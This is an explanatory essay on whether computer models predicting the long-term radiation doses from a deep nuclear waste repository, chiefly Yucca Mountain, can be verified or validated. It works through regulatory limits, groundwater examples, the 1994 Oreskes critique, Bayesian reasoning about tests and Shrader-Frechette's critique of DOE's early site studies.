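# Can predictions of a nuclear waste repository's distant future be validated?

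## What a repository assessment predicts and how models are tested

A geological repository is a mined facility deep underground for the permanent disposal of the most dangerous radioactive waste: spent fuel from nuclear reactors and the intensely radioactive residue left after reprocessing that fuel. People in the field often call both "high-level waste". The United States has more than 99,000 tons of civilian spent fuel and adds about 2,000 tons a year, according to a House committee memo that Hill Heat reposted in *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). For now, the fuel is stored at 75 sites in 33 states.

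Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Storage at the surface is safe as long as people guard, maintain and eventually replace the casks, but nobody can promise they will do so for that long. Waste buried deep in rock doesn't need this upkeep, so the United States, like most countries with nuclear plants, has opted for deep disposal, as Kessler, Swift and colleagues noted in *Recommendations on Postclosure Aspects of Generic Standards* (2023), a report for the American Nuclear Society.

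After the tunnels close, radionuclides (radioactive kinds of atom) would reach people mainly through water. The engineered barriers are the solid waste form, a metal package around it and, in the design for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a metal "drip shield" over the package. The rock provides natural barriers by limiting how much water reaches the waste, slowing the water that leaves, and holding back many radionuclides, which stick to mineral surfaces.

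Because nobody can wait to see whether a nuclear waste repository leaks, its developer submits a performance assessment, which is a linked set of models. The models estimate how well the repository will contain its waste and what radiation dose people may receive over 10,000 years or even a million. People disagree about whether such a prediction can be shown to be right, or right enough to act on, and what kind of test could show it.

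### Yucca Mountain and its dose limits

Much of the argument concerns Yucca Mountain, a ridge 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. For nearly 40 years it has been the only place the US government has considered for this waste, as Racker, Mueller and colleagues wrote in *Why a Nevada congressional candidate is pro-Yucca Mountain* (2026).

As the developer, the Department of Energy (DOE) studied the site, designed the repository and would build and run it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes that standard into its licensing rules and decides whether DOE gets a licence. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board independently reviews DOE's science but has no regulatory power, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board*. Other countries divide the work differently. In Sweden and Finland, for example,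 the utilities have set up a private company to act as developer, according to *Technical Lessons to Learn in Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* by Rechard, Cotton and colleagues.

The EPA's standard for Yucca Mountain limits the yearly dose to a hypothetical person who lives about 18 km from the repository, with a diet and way of life typical of the area today. The limit is 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal, and 100 millirem a year from then until a million years. The EPA published both figures in the Federal Register (2008), and the NRC copied them into its own rule, *§ 63.311 Individual protection standard after permanent closure*. A millirem is a unit of dose adjusted for the harm the radiation can do. Rechard and colleagues estimate that a person at sea level receives about 100 millirem a year from natural sources.

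The second limit resulted from a lawsuit. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to base its standard on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 the academy advised that the assessment should extend to the time of greatest risk, within the period when the site's geology stays stable, roughly a million years. But the EPA's 2001 rule stopped at 10,000 years, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down that cut-off as inconsistent with the academy's advice. The EPA notes that the court did not find the standard unprotective. The agency added the longer period in 2008.

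DOE must show a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet these limits, but it does not have to prove that it will. In an earlier rule, issued in 1985, the EPA conceded that proof of a repository's future performance "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" (quoted in Swift, 2019, *Evaluating Compliance with Long-Term Regulatory Standards*, training slides from Sandia National Laboratories).

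DOE applied for a licence in June 2008. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application for policy reasons. In 2013 a court ordered the NRC to continue, and in 2015 the NRC's technical review concluded that the repository met the safety requirements for the period after closure. About 300 formal objections from Nevada and other parties remain unresolved, the commissioners have made no final decision, and DOE has taken no steps to restart the proceedings.

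As of late 2026, Yucca Mountain is still the only place where federal law allows permanent disposal of high-level waste, although Congress last funded the project more than a decade ago (Acharya, *Congress welcomes Trump’s nuclear waste plan*, 2026). The White House now wants Congress to drop it as the sole site. By September, DOE had signed memoranda with six states that may host nuclear "innovation campuses", which might include waste disposal. Nevada's senators announced a bill in August to bar the site permanently (Portuondo, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, 2026). In October, Boger reported a similar move by Nevada Democrats, including Representative Dina Titus (*Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*, 2026). On 20 November, nuclear companies and organisations were still asking Congress to approve the evaluation of volunteer sites (EcoPortal,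 *El sector nuclear pide al Congreso avanzar con una solución*, 2026).

### The chain from rain to dose

Analysts begin an assessment by listing every feature, event and process that might affect the repository, estimating how probable each one is, and deciding which to include in the calculation. For the Yucca Mountain application, they considered 374 and kept 152, by Swift's count. The NRC's rule excludes anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring, and DOE could also leave out items that would not significantly change the results. The analysts then sorted the remaining items into four scenario classes: the repository ages undisturbed, some packages or drip shields fail early because of defects, magma reaches the tunnels, or earthquakes cause damage.

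In the undisturbed case the calculation follows the water:

1. Some of the rain that falls on the mountain soaks in instead of evaporating or running off. The amount depends on the future climate.
2. This water percolates down through the rock above the water table, and part of it seeps into the waste tunnels. Heat from the waste affects how much arrives, and when.
3. The drip shields and packages corrode, at rates that depend on temperature, humidity and the chemistry of the water.
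4. Once a package has an opening, the waste inside breaks down and radionuclides begin to leave.
5. The radionuclides travel down to the water table and then sideways with the groundwater. Some of them lag far behind the water because they keep sticking to the rock.
6. The hypothetical person 18 km away uses water from a well, and the last model in the chain converts the radionuclides in that water into a yearly dose.

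The output of each step is the input to the next, so an error in estimating seepage affects the calculated corrosion, release and dose. The other scenarios interrupt this sequence at different points. An earthquake, for instance, can damage a package long before corrosion would have opened it.

Analysts ran many of the detailed physical models separately and fed simplified results into the overall model, for example as a curve fitted to the output of a larger program. Modellers call this "abstraction". It is necessary in practice, but it means that a test of the detailed corrosion model only indirectly tests the overall model, which calculates the dose.

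About 400 of the inputs are uncertain in the version that DOE submitted with its application. The analysts gave each of these a range of possible values, drew one value from every range, ran the whole chain of models, and then repeated the process with new values. For the earthquake scenarios, 300 sets of values gave 300 curves of expected dose against time. The NRC compares the mean of the calculated doses with the limit. In DOE's results, the mean peaked at 0.24 millirem a year within the first 10,000 years and at 2.0 millirem a year within a million years. If the chain of models is right, these peaks are about one-sixtieth and one-fiftieth of the limits for those periods.

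"Prediction" may be too strong a word for these numbers. Staff of the NRC and its Swedish counterpart made this point in *Regulatory Perspectives on Model Validation in High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Programs* (1999), arguing that the best anyone can expect is an estimate of how a repository would perform under assumed future conditions.

### Conceptual model, equations, code and numbers

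When people in this field say "the model", they may mean any of several things, and each can go wrong on its own.

The conceptual model describes which processes and structures matter at the site. One conceptual model is that water moves slowly through tiny pores throughout the rock, and another is that it runs along a few connected cracks. The mathematical model turns this description into equations, typically by combining conservation of mass with Darcy's law, the standard relation between the slope of the water table and the flow of groundwater. The computer code solves the equations using parameters, which are numerical inputs such as the permeability of a rock layer. The NRC and Swedish staff thought that fairly standard methods could determine whether the equations and their numerical solution were correct, so they focused their proposals on the conceptual model.

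A small calculation shows why that is the hard part. In the simplest case of steady flow through uniform rock, Darcy's law gives

water speed = hydraulic conductivity × slope of the water table ÷ porosity

Hydraulic conductivity measures how easily water passes through the rock (loosely, its permeability). Porosity here means the share of the rock's volume through which water flows. In an invented example, the conductivity is 100 metres per year, the water table drops 1 metre per kilometre (a slope of 0.001), and the porosity is 0.1. The water then moves at 100 × 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 1 metre per year, so it takes 1,000 years to travel 1 km.

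If the water instead flows only through connected cracks that make up a thousandth of the rock, porosity falls to 0.001, the speed rises to 100 metres per year, and the same kilometre takes 10 years. The same amount of water still crosses each square metre of rock, 0.1 cubic metres a year, but it has a hundredth of the room and so moves a hundred times as fast. Over 18 km, the journey takes 18,000 years in the first case and 180 years in the second, so only the first exceeds the 10,000 years in the EPA's standard.

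Awkwardly, measurements of water levels and total flow cannot tell these two cases apart, because in a steady flow neither depends on the porosity. A tracer test can. Hydrologists put a harmless chemical into one well and time its arrival at another, though usually over a distance far shorter than 18 km. And while the choice between 0.1 and 0.001 looks like a choice of parameter, it really comes from the conceptual model, pores or cracks. (Real rock often has both, and a radionuclide that soaks from a crack into the pores beside it travels more slowly than the water does.)

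### Four words for checking a model

Modellers use "verification", "calibration", "validation" and "confirmation" for different kinds of checking, though outsiders easily take them for synonyms. Some philosophers object to using "verification" and "validation" for any model of a natural system, because both words suggest that the model has been shown to be true. Modellers ordinarily mean something more modest by them.

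Verification checks that a code solves its equations correctly. Modellers run the code on a problem simple enough to have an exact solution, or compare its output with that of other codes. With a porosity of 0.1, a verified code should return 1,000 years for the kilometre above, even if the real rock is full of cracks, because the check concerns only the mathematics. A team can complete this kind of verification within an ordinary project.

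Calibration means adjusting parameters until a model's output matches measurements already made. A hydrologist might raise or lower the conductivity until the computed water levels agree with the levels in the wells. Calibration is also routine and takes no longer than collecting the data. But a good match is weak evidence by itself, because the modeller adjusted the parameters to produce it. In the example, even a perfect match to the water levels would leave the travel time uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

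Validation, which is contested, means showing that a model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. The NRC and Swedish staff quote a 1993 International Atomic Energy Agency definition, under which modellers compare predictions with field observations and experiments until the model is acceptably accurate over the conditions in which they will use it. Under the same definition, what counts as "acceptable" is a matter of judgment and varies with the problem.

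Within a human lifetime, people can test predictions about parts of a repository against measurements. They can leave metal samples in hot salty water for some years and compare the corrosion with what a model predicted, or time how long a tracer takes to travel between two wells. The NRC and Swedish staff say that such a comparison is "precluded" for the whole repository over the whole period. They add that even a short test can be hard to interpret, since a mismatch between prediction and measurement may come from the model or from imprecise input data. Natural analogues, such as ancient uranium deposits, provide evidence over long periods, but there is no record of their initial conditions.

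Confirmation is a weaker notion, in which successful tests can add support for a model but never make that support complete. NRC regulations require the developer to run a "performance confirmation program" that checks data, parameters and modelling assumptions as far as practicable. This work can begin at once and continue for decades. The NRC also requires DOE to keep the waste retrievable for up to 50 years after it starts putting packages underground. Monitoring for all 50 years would cover 0.5 percent of the first 10,000 years and 0.005 percent of the full million, and it would cover the period when the packages are newest and corrosion has had the least time to act.

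## The argument that models of open natural systems cannot be verified

The best-known attack on the testing of such models is *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), by two earth scientists and a philosopher. They argued that nobody can verify or validate a computer model of a natural system, however many tests it passes. They drew their examples from groundwater and rock chemistry and mentioned Yucca Mountain several times. In their experience, claims to have verified or validated a model were especially common where public policy was at stake.

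They used "verify" to mean "demonstrate the truth of", which is the dictionary meaning and probably how most members of the public understand the word. Engineers use it to mean checking a computer code.

### The premises

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can demonstrate the truth of a statement only in a closed system, one in which they have specified everything that bears on the result. Proofs in mathematics and logic qualify.
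2. Models of natural systems are never closed. Their parameters are incomplete, the measurements behind those parameters come from a smaller scale than the model uses, and the data themselves rest on assumptions. Every prediction also needs extra assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses, to connect the theory to the site.
3. Results are non-unique: different models can produce the same output, so data that fit one model will also fit others.
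4. Two errors in a model can cancel each other, and often nobody can tell that this has happened. A faulty model may then look correct.
5. A match between prediction and observation does not prove the model. To reason "if the model is true, the wells will show this level; they do show it; so the model is true" is to commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent.
6. A model that fits all past and present data may still fail later, because small errors in the inputs can grow over long periods and because the natural system may change.

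The conclusion is that verification is impossible. A successful test can offer confirmation, which is always partial.

An everyday example in the paper illustrates both closure and the fallacy. Someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, and a friend finds the house empty and decides that the statement was false. The speaker had gone out because their mother had died. The statement was sincere but incomplete, since it made no allowance for emergencies. Now suppose the friend finds the speaker at home working and concludes that it must be raining. That conclusion may be wrong, because people also stay home to work in good weather.

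Oreskes and colleagues say that the premise about closed systems follows from the laws of symbolic logic, which seems too strong. If one statement entails another and the first is true, then the second is true, whether or not the system is closed. The example shows that people rarely manage to write down a first statement complete enough to entail the second, and this weaker claim is enough for the argument.

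The claim about scale is more concrete. A groundwater model divides the rock into blocks that are metres to kilometres across, and the modeller must give each block a conductivity. Most measurements come from much smaller volumes of rock. A pumping test can sometimes measure conductivity at the scale of a block, but nobody runs one for every block, and enough closely spaced drill holes might change the very properties that the hydrologist wants to measure. To know the parameters perfectly, the paper notes, one would have to mine out the whole region. (For a repository, that would mean removing the natural barrier in order to check it.)

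The data also depend on assumptions. Because they lack data on reaction rates, geochemists commonly assume that the minerals in a rock have reached chemical equilibrium with the water, but many rocks contain evidence of disequilibrium.

The openness of natural systems is enough on its own to show that models of them cannot be verified. The points about non-uniqueness, cancelling errors and the fallacy are meant to rebut the natural objection that a good test result can make up for whatever the modeller left out.

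### Two aquifers with the same water table

An invented example shows how non-uniqueness arises even in a very simple system. Suppose rain soaks evenly into a strip of ground 2 km wide. The water flows through an aquifer (a layer of permeable rock) about 50 metres thick and drains into a river along one edge. No water crosses the other edge. In a steady state, all the water that soaks in must reach the river, and combining this with Darcy's law gives

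height of the water table above the river, at the far edge = recharge × width² ÷ (2 × conductivity × thickness)

Recharge is the depth of water that soaks in each year. With a recharge of 0.01 metres a year and a conductivity of 100 metres a year, the height is 0.01 × 2,000² ÷ (2 × 100 × 50) = 4 metres. If both recharge and conductivity are ten times higher, the height is still 4 metres. The levels at every other point also stay the same, because recharge and conductivity enter the formula for them only as a ratio. A hydrologist with a perfect set of water levels could therefore work out that ratio, but not recharge or conductivity separately.

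But the water moves ten times as fast in the second case, because ten times as much of it passes through the same pores. With a porosity of 0.1, water that starts 1 km from the river takes about 350 years to get there in the first case and about 35 years in the second. In the earlier example of pores and cracks, the problem was an unknown porosity, but here the porosity is known and the water levels still don't give the travel time.

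A hydrologist would rightly object that we can measure other things. A good estimate of the groundwater flow into the river would settle the question, because each metre of riverbank receives 20 cubic metres a year in the first case and 200 in the second. The 1994 paper describes models as underdetermined by the available data, but people can collect more. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2011) recommend a similar approach for hydrology, deliberately building several competing models and testing them systematically against one another.

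This helps, but each new kind of measurement rules out only some of the rival models. Measuring the flow into the river, for instance, does not determine the porosity, and a real aquifer has different properties in every block. Non-uniqueness therefore seems more like a practical problem, whose size varies from site to site, than a proof of impossibility. Rival models that fit the data and give the same dose are harmless. The important question for a repository is whether any of the remaining models gives a dose above the limit.

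The same example shows how errors can cancel. If the true values are the low ones and a modeller uses the high ones, both inputs are wrong by a factor of ten, but the water levels come out exactly right. This does no harm if the model is used only to find today's water levels. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, argues more generally that a model can predict well without having the correct mechanism.

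But if the climate becomes wetter and another centimetre of water soaks in each year, the true recharge doubles from 1 to 2 centimetres, and the water table at the far edge rises from 4 metres to 8. In the faulty model, recharge goes from 10 to 11 centimetres, and the water table rises only from 4 metres to 4.4. The errors cancelled only under the conditions in which the modeller had checked the model, and those conditions will almost certainly change over 10,000 years.

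### "Validation" and the forced fit

Oreskes and colleagues treat "validation" separately because the word has a weaker sense that doesn't imply truth. A valid contract is one that nobody has annulled, and a valid argument contains no obvious errors of logic. By analogy, a valid model would be internally consistent and free of known flaws. They accept that a general-purpose code, such as the widely used groundwater program MODFLOW, might be valid in this sense. But once a modeller applies the code to a particular site, the results depend on the numbers entered and on assumptions about the site, and either can be wrong even if the code is sound.

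Official definitions set a much higher standard. A 1986 DOE assessment of Yucca Mountain defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". A 1982 glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency described a validated model as "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system". According to the paper, establishing that a model does this is "not even a theoretical possibility".

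Oreskes and colleagues also thought that the vocabulary of verification and validation encourages modellers to report favourable results. They had never seen the statement "the empirical data invalidate this model" in a paper. This was an impression, not a survey finding, and it has a fairly innocent explanation, since modellers usually adjust a model that doesn't fit before they publish. They suggested neutral grades such as "excellent", "good", "fair" and "poor", which at least invite readers to ask what the model is being compared with.

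Some hydrologists divide their measurements in two, calibrate the model on one part and then compare it with the other, a step they call verification. If the model matched the second part without further adjustment, it would have passed a real test, though that still wouldn't prove it correct. But according to the 1994 paper, the model nearly always needs more tuning at this stage, which makes the step more calibration rather than verification.

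They borrow the term "empirical adequacy" from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that science aims for agreement with what people can observe because truth is out of reach. They say a calibrated model has only "forced empirical adequacy", because somebody adjusted it to fit the data, and more data will require more adjustments. They invite the reader to compare how "verified" and "forced empirical adequacy" would sound in a case for the long-term safety of a waste site.

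The phrase is apt, but the evidence that models "almost invariably" need this extra tuning is a single page of a 1982 textbook on groundwater modelling. The point is also stronger for models with more adjustable numbers. A good fit to 200 measurements is informative if the model has only three adjustable numbers, because such a model can easily fail to fit however they are set, but it may reveal very little if the model has hundreds. Oreskes makes roughly this distinction in a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, when she warns that *unconstrained* calibration will hide a flaw in the concept behind a model.

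### Whether the argument proves too much

The 1994 paper concludes that "we can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind". If so, the inability to verify a repository model is not specific to repositories. Nobody can verify the engineering model of a bridge in this sense either, yet people sensibly drive across bridges. Because the argument applies equally to the best and worst models, a regulator can't use it to tell them apart.

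Some of the disagreement is only about words. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, use "verification" in the engineers' sense and think people can do it with a high degree of confidence, but they regard validation as the major bottleneck. This does not contradict Oreskes and colleagues, who call comparing a code with an exact solution "bench-marking" and consider it a critical step. They add that people build numerical models precisely for problems that have no exact solution, so bench-marking cannot check the models' results on those problems.

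Not everyone accepts that the difference is verbal. Patrick Roache, who wrote the first textbook on verification and validation in computational science, has published a book arguing that critics misapply the philosophy of Karl Popper to computational physics, according to a synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's. (Popper held that observations can refute a theory but never prove it.)

The choice of words still matters when officials act on them. The hydrologists Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft had already warned, in an earlier version of the critique, that people generally take a "validated" model to be a true one. The advice about language has had some influence in other fields. *Guidance on the use of complex systems models for economic evaluations*, written for public health, accepts that a model cannot be proved valid and describes validation as a process of increasing confidence.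 *Modelling Exposure by Spraying Activities* follows Oreskes in preferring the word "evaluation". It is less clear whether any of this changes how people build models, and *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment* says that philosophical arguments alone will have little effect on modelling practice.

It is more useful to ask how open a system is and whether what a model leaves out affects the answer. Oreskes later wrote that calling a model open "is not the same as calling it 'bad'". Even a card game is open in real life, because somebody may cheat. She sorts openness into three kinds. Modellers may have framed the problem wrongly or left out something important, their equations may describe the natural process poorly, or their numerical inputs may represent it poorly.

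The 1994 argument applies to some parts of a repository assessment much more than to others. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, more or less regardless of its surroundings, so physicists can predict how much will remain in 100,000 years with far more confidence than anyone can forecast next spring's rain. A prediction is therefore not unreliable merely because it concerns the distant future. Predictions of how much water will enter the tunnels then are much more vulnerable to the argument, because the amount depends on the climate, the cracks in the rock and possibly factors nobody has identified.

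### How much a passed test is worth

The charge of affirming the consequent applies to anyone who claims that a passed test proves a model, but not to someone who claims only that it makes the model more probable. Oreskes and colleagues accept that confirmation is a matter of degree, and that a model's underlying concept becomes more probable as successful tests grow in number and diversity, but they don't say by how much.

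Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to work it out:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a good model passes ÷ chance that a bad model passes)

Suppose that a model is as likely to be good as bad, and that a good model passes a test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.6. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is good by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. Three passes raise the odds to about 2.37 to 1, a probability of 0.70. This assumes that the tests are independent, so that a model's success in one doesn't alter its chances in the next. If any model that passes one test is bound to pass the other two, three passes count as one.

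| Tests passed (starting from even odds) | Odds afterwards | Probability that the model is good |
|---|---|---|
| One, with pass rates of 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.33 to 1 | 0.57 |
| Three of these, independent | 2.37 to 1 | 0.70 |
| Three of these, completely dependent | 1.33 to 1 | 0.57 |
| Sixteen of these, independent | about 100 to 1 | 0.99 |
| One hard test, with pass rates of 0.8 and 0.1 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
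| One comparison after tuning that makes any model fit | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

Passing one test that bad models usually fail is better evidence for a model than passing three that bad models usually pass. The bottom row gives the numbers for forced empirical adequacy, where the modeller would have tuned even a bad model until it fitted, so the fit is no evidence that the model is good.

In a 1991 report on validating repository models, scientists at Sandia National Laboratories argued that testing a model under conditions irrelevant to regulatory compliance wastes resources and may lead people to reject a model that is good enough for its purpose. Oreskes and colleagues replied that success in varied and unfamiliar conditions gives important support to the concept behind the model. Bayes' rule mostly supports their reply, because tests under very different conditions are less likely to share the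 same hidden error. But the Sandia scientists' objection is reasonable when a model fails under conditions that will never arise at the repository.

So a Bayesian can answer the logical objection, but two difficulties remain for a repository. First, nobody knows the pass rate for bad models, since "bad" includes models that are wrong in ways nobody has thought of. Second, the figure of 0.6 is an assumption, and people who disagree about it will disagree about the conclusion.

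The other difficulty is that "good", to a regulator, means accurate over 10,000 years or more. Suppose one model is accurate for a century and badly wrong afterwards, while another is accurate throughout. Both are equally likely to pass a 20-year test, so the result can't help tell them apart, and neither can a hundred more 20-year tests. Short tests support a long prediction only to the extent that whatever would make the prediction wrong would also cause detectable errors during the tests.

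### Adequate for what purpose

Many philosophers and modellers now think that the truth of a whole model is the wrong thing to test. Modellers simplify on purpose, so they know before testing a model that it isn't literally true. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* illustrates this with a model of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe. The model represents a forest as a grid of squares, each of which goes from open ground to birch to mixed woodland to mature beech and back again. When an old beech falls, sunlight may kill its neighbour to the north. Starting from a random arrangement, the grid soon becomes patchy, much as the real forest was.

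On Weisberg's account, evidence can confirm a hypothesis about how a model relates to the world, rather than the model itself. For the forest model, the hypothesis might be that sunlight killing neighbouring trees is enough to make a forest patchy. That could be true even though the model is not, since real forests do not consist of squares. For a repository, the hypothesis would be something like "the real dose will not exceed the calculated one".

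Rykiel has a similar view of the word "validate". To validate a model is to show that it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use in a stated context. A validated model can still be scientifically wrong, and it needs validating again if the context changes. Rykiel agrees with the 1994 paper that such a test can't establish a model's scientific content. He finds that environmental modellers' most common failing is not stating the requirements.

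The philosopher Wendy Parker defends a standard of this kind, which she calls "adequacy for purpose". Evaluators ask whether particular people are likely to achieve a particular aim by using a model in a particular way. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker (2019) argue that the approach has practical implications for Earth system models, the large simulations that climate scientists use.

This standard avoids most of the 1994 argument. If truth isn't the goal, it doesn't matter that nobody can prove a model true. It also doesn't matter that ten different models fit the data, provided all ten serve the purpose equally well.

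Oreskes and colleagues had already answered a version of this argument. In the same 1991 report, the Sandia group proposed that a repository model need only be "adequate" for a "given purpose", namely compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this "begs the question of whether the regulations are adequate".

The later history of Yucca Mountain partly supports the reply. Until the court struck down the EPA's 10,000-year cut-off, a model could fully serve its official purpose without covering anything later. In DOE's own results, the mean dose peaks after the cut-off at about eight times its earlier maximum, so such a model would have left out the period of greatest risk.

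A related worry is who sets the purpose. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had suggested that when a quantity is too uncertain to predict, people should change the performance criterion to something more plausible but still acceptable. That is often sensible, but it also tempts people to regulate whatever the models happen to predict well, and Oreskes and colleagues ask who decides what is acceptable. This is an objection to a badly chosen purpose, and judging a model by its adequacy works just as well with a different purpose. Someone who thinks compliance is too narrow can ask instead whether the model is adequate for protecting people who live near the site.

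For repositories, the greater obstacle is finding out whether a model is adequate for its purpose. Nobody can measure the radiation dose in the year 12,000, so evaluators have to judge how closely the tests they can run resemble the model's intended use. It is better to ask whether a model is adequate for its purpose than whether it is true, but for a repository that question isn't much easier to answer.

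### Which predictions have a track record

Oreskes and colleagues concluded in 1994 that the primary value of models is heuristic, meaning that they help people think and decide what to study next. A modeller can vary the inputs one at a time to see which matter, then have those measured in the field. Models can also reveal discrepancies in other models, and they are most useful when used to challenge existing ideas. Oreskes and colleagues warned that any scientist asked to validate a predetermined result should be suspicious.

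This doesn't follow from the impossibility of verification, because weather forecasts come from models of an open system and are plainly useful as predictions. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) reports that 90 percent of next-day high temperatures in the United States fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service forecast. The margin was 14°F for a forecast that tomorrow's high would be the same as today's. These margins can be found by comparing many forecasts with measured temperatures, without verifying the model.

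Oreskes's later essay deals with this better than the 1994 paper did, because she examines where scientists have predicted well. Her cases are weather, the motions of the planets and simple mechanics. These systems repeat, or people can easily repeat them in a laboratory, and scientists have corrected their models after many failed predictions. The planets also involve only a few quantities, all of them measurable. The US weather service issues about 10 million forecasts a year, so it has had many errors to learn from. She argues that geology has no comparable record of predicting complex systems that don't repeat.

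A repository has none of these advantages. Each repository is a single experiment in its own rock, and the result will come long after everyone who worked on the model has died. This objection is based on experience rather than logic. Unlike the 1994 argument, it explains why people should trust an eclipse prediction more than a dose prediction, even though both come from unverifiable models.

Even a good record of predictions can mislead. In the sixteenth century, astronomers who used Ptolemy's Earth-centred system predicted the positions of the planets more accurately than followers of Copernicus did, and this changed only when Kepler introduced elliptical orbits decades later. Oreskes takes this as a warning that false models can make true predictions. A defender of adequacy for purpose could reply that Ptolemy's model was adequate for finding Mars in the sky. Both are right, but the warning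 applies more closely to the repository. Astronomers kept using Ptolemy's model for the kind of prediction they had already checked, whereas repository modellers have to predict far beyond anything they have checked, where a model that fits for the wrong reasons is most likely to fail.

The essay describes a "complexity paradox" in which adding processes to make a model more realistic also makes it harder for modellers to tell whether their tests of it are meaningful. It cites a 1973 study of how radionuclides move through ecosystems, in which adding variables reduced the bias from any one of them but increased the overall uncertainty because the measurement errors accumulated. The paradox is relevant to DOE's model, which has hundreds of uncertain inputs.

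Oreskes thinks the long-range forecasts for Yucca Mountain have some use. If the calculated releases are too high, DOE might change the design or the government might stop the project. But nobody can compare these forecasts with observations, so they can't improve scientific knowledge. She would rather scientists offer "what if" scenarios, which describe the likely consequences of different choices, including the best and worst cases.

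Her example shows how hard it is to keep people from reading a scenario as a forecast. In the spring of 1997, the National Weather Service issued two outlooks for the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota. One assumed no more rain or snow and gave a crest of 47.5 feet, and the other assumed some and gave 49 feet. Local officials treated the figures as facts, even though the Weather Service had attached disclaimers, and the town prepared for 51 feet. The river reached 54 feet and caused between one and two billion dollars' worth of damage. A licensing decision for a repository depends even more on the calculated number, because the NRC has to compare it with a fixed limit.

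## Shrader-Frechette's critique of the reasoning used at Yucca Mountain

The 1994 argument covers models of natural systems in general, so it can't show whether the work at Yucca Mountain was done well. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who co-wrote it with two others, had already tried to judge that work in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993). She went through the studies that DOE and its contractors had produced and picked out inferences she considered invalid. She concluded that the United States should put off permanent burial for about a century and store the waste where people could monitor it.

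Shrader-Frechette mainly criticises DOE's 1992 *Early Site Suitability Evaluation*, in which a DOE team reached favourable conclusions about every factor it considered. Fourteen outside reviewers examined the work. DOE did not apply for a licence until 2008, so she was criticising early site studies, not the later performance assessment.

### No known route to failure

An appeal to ignorance has the form "we know of no way in which this could fail, so it will not fail". One of Shrader-Frechette's examples is DOE's finding on movements of the earth's crust. DOE wrote that "no mechanisms have been identified" by which these movements could cause unacceptable releases, and concluded that it had no grounds for calling the site "not likely to meet" the requirement.

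Read literally, the double negative means only that DOE had found nothing to rule the site out, which is a fair reason to keep investigating. But the 1992 evaluation allowed only two verdicts, suitable and unsuitable. If current information did not show that the site was unsuitable, the team recorded at least a "lower-level suitability finding". Shrader-Frechette wanted a third verdict, that the evidence was not yet sufficient either way. Several outside reviewers also complained about having only two choices when there was "not enough defensible, site-specific information" for either.

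DOE's team replied that its siting guidelines did not permit a "no decision" finding. Most of the reviewers also signed a statement calling the conclusions "balanced and defensible". Shrader-Frechette thinks the reviewers were only answering the question DOE had set them. She may be right, but their signatures make the panel less clear support for her argument than she suggests.

The assessors' best defence is that they had looked for problems and found none. Shrader-Frechette accepts that this can be good evidence after an exhaustive search, so the disagreement is about how good the search was. Suppose the probability of a serious flaw was 50 percent before the investigation. If the investigation had a 90 percent chance of catching such a flaw, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9 percent. If it had only a 20 percent chance, the probability falls only to 44 percent.

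Some of the searches she describes were superficial. One group of assessors had not measured how much water soaks into the mountain or considered flow through cracks, but still concluded that the repository would cause less than one health effect every 1,400 years. Her criticism has held up well, since DOE later raised its estimates of the water flow.

She also accuses DOE of begging the question, or assuming what it needed to prove. The 1992 team expected releases of radionuclides from the facility to be "minimal", while admitting that nobody had yet developed a model of how they would disperse at the site. The team could answer that an expectation is only a forecast for later work to check. That is reasonable for a research plan but not for a finding of suitability. (A further charge, affirming the consequent, is the one that Oreskes and colleagues took up in 1994.)

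### From short tests and small samples to millennia

Shrader-Frechette also criticizes the inference that what held during a short period of observation will hold for 10,000 years. Yucca Mountain researchers called one 304-day investigation "long-term", and rainfall records for the site covered about 30 years. Tests of the waste canisters lasted around three years, though DOE expected the canisters to survive for 300 to 1,000 years. In some one-year tests in groundwater and volcanic rock at 200°C, every canister made of the planned material cracked.

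K. V. Hodges, a geologist at MIT and one of the outside reviewers, called it "patently absurd" to try to predict the probability of volcanic disruption over 10,000 years. The whole panel agreed that standard statistical methods cannot quantify the uncertainties in forecasts of volcanic activity and crustal movement.

Shrader-Frechette agrees that all induction extrapolates, and says that historical geology depends on it. But she objects to the precision that regulators wanted over such a long period, when an error could be disastrous. The assessors could reply that they used physics, chemistry and a much longer geological record, as well as projecting a few years of readings forward. Some, for example, relied on the absence of significant fault movement at the site for 500,000 years.

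This defence is much stronger for rock than for metal. Geologists can date a volcanic field's past, but a newly chosen alloy has no such record, and extrapolating from a three-year test to 1,000 years means going more than 300 times beyond the period observed. In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences judged that scientists could bound the geological processes at Yucca Mountain well enough to assess them over a million years. That judgment contradicts Shrader-Frechette's broadest claim, but not her complaint about the canisters.

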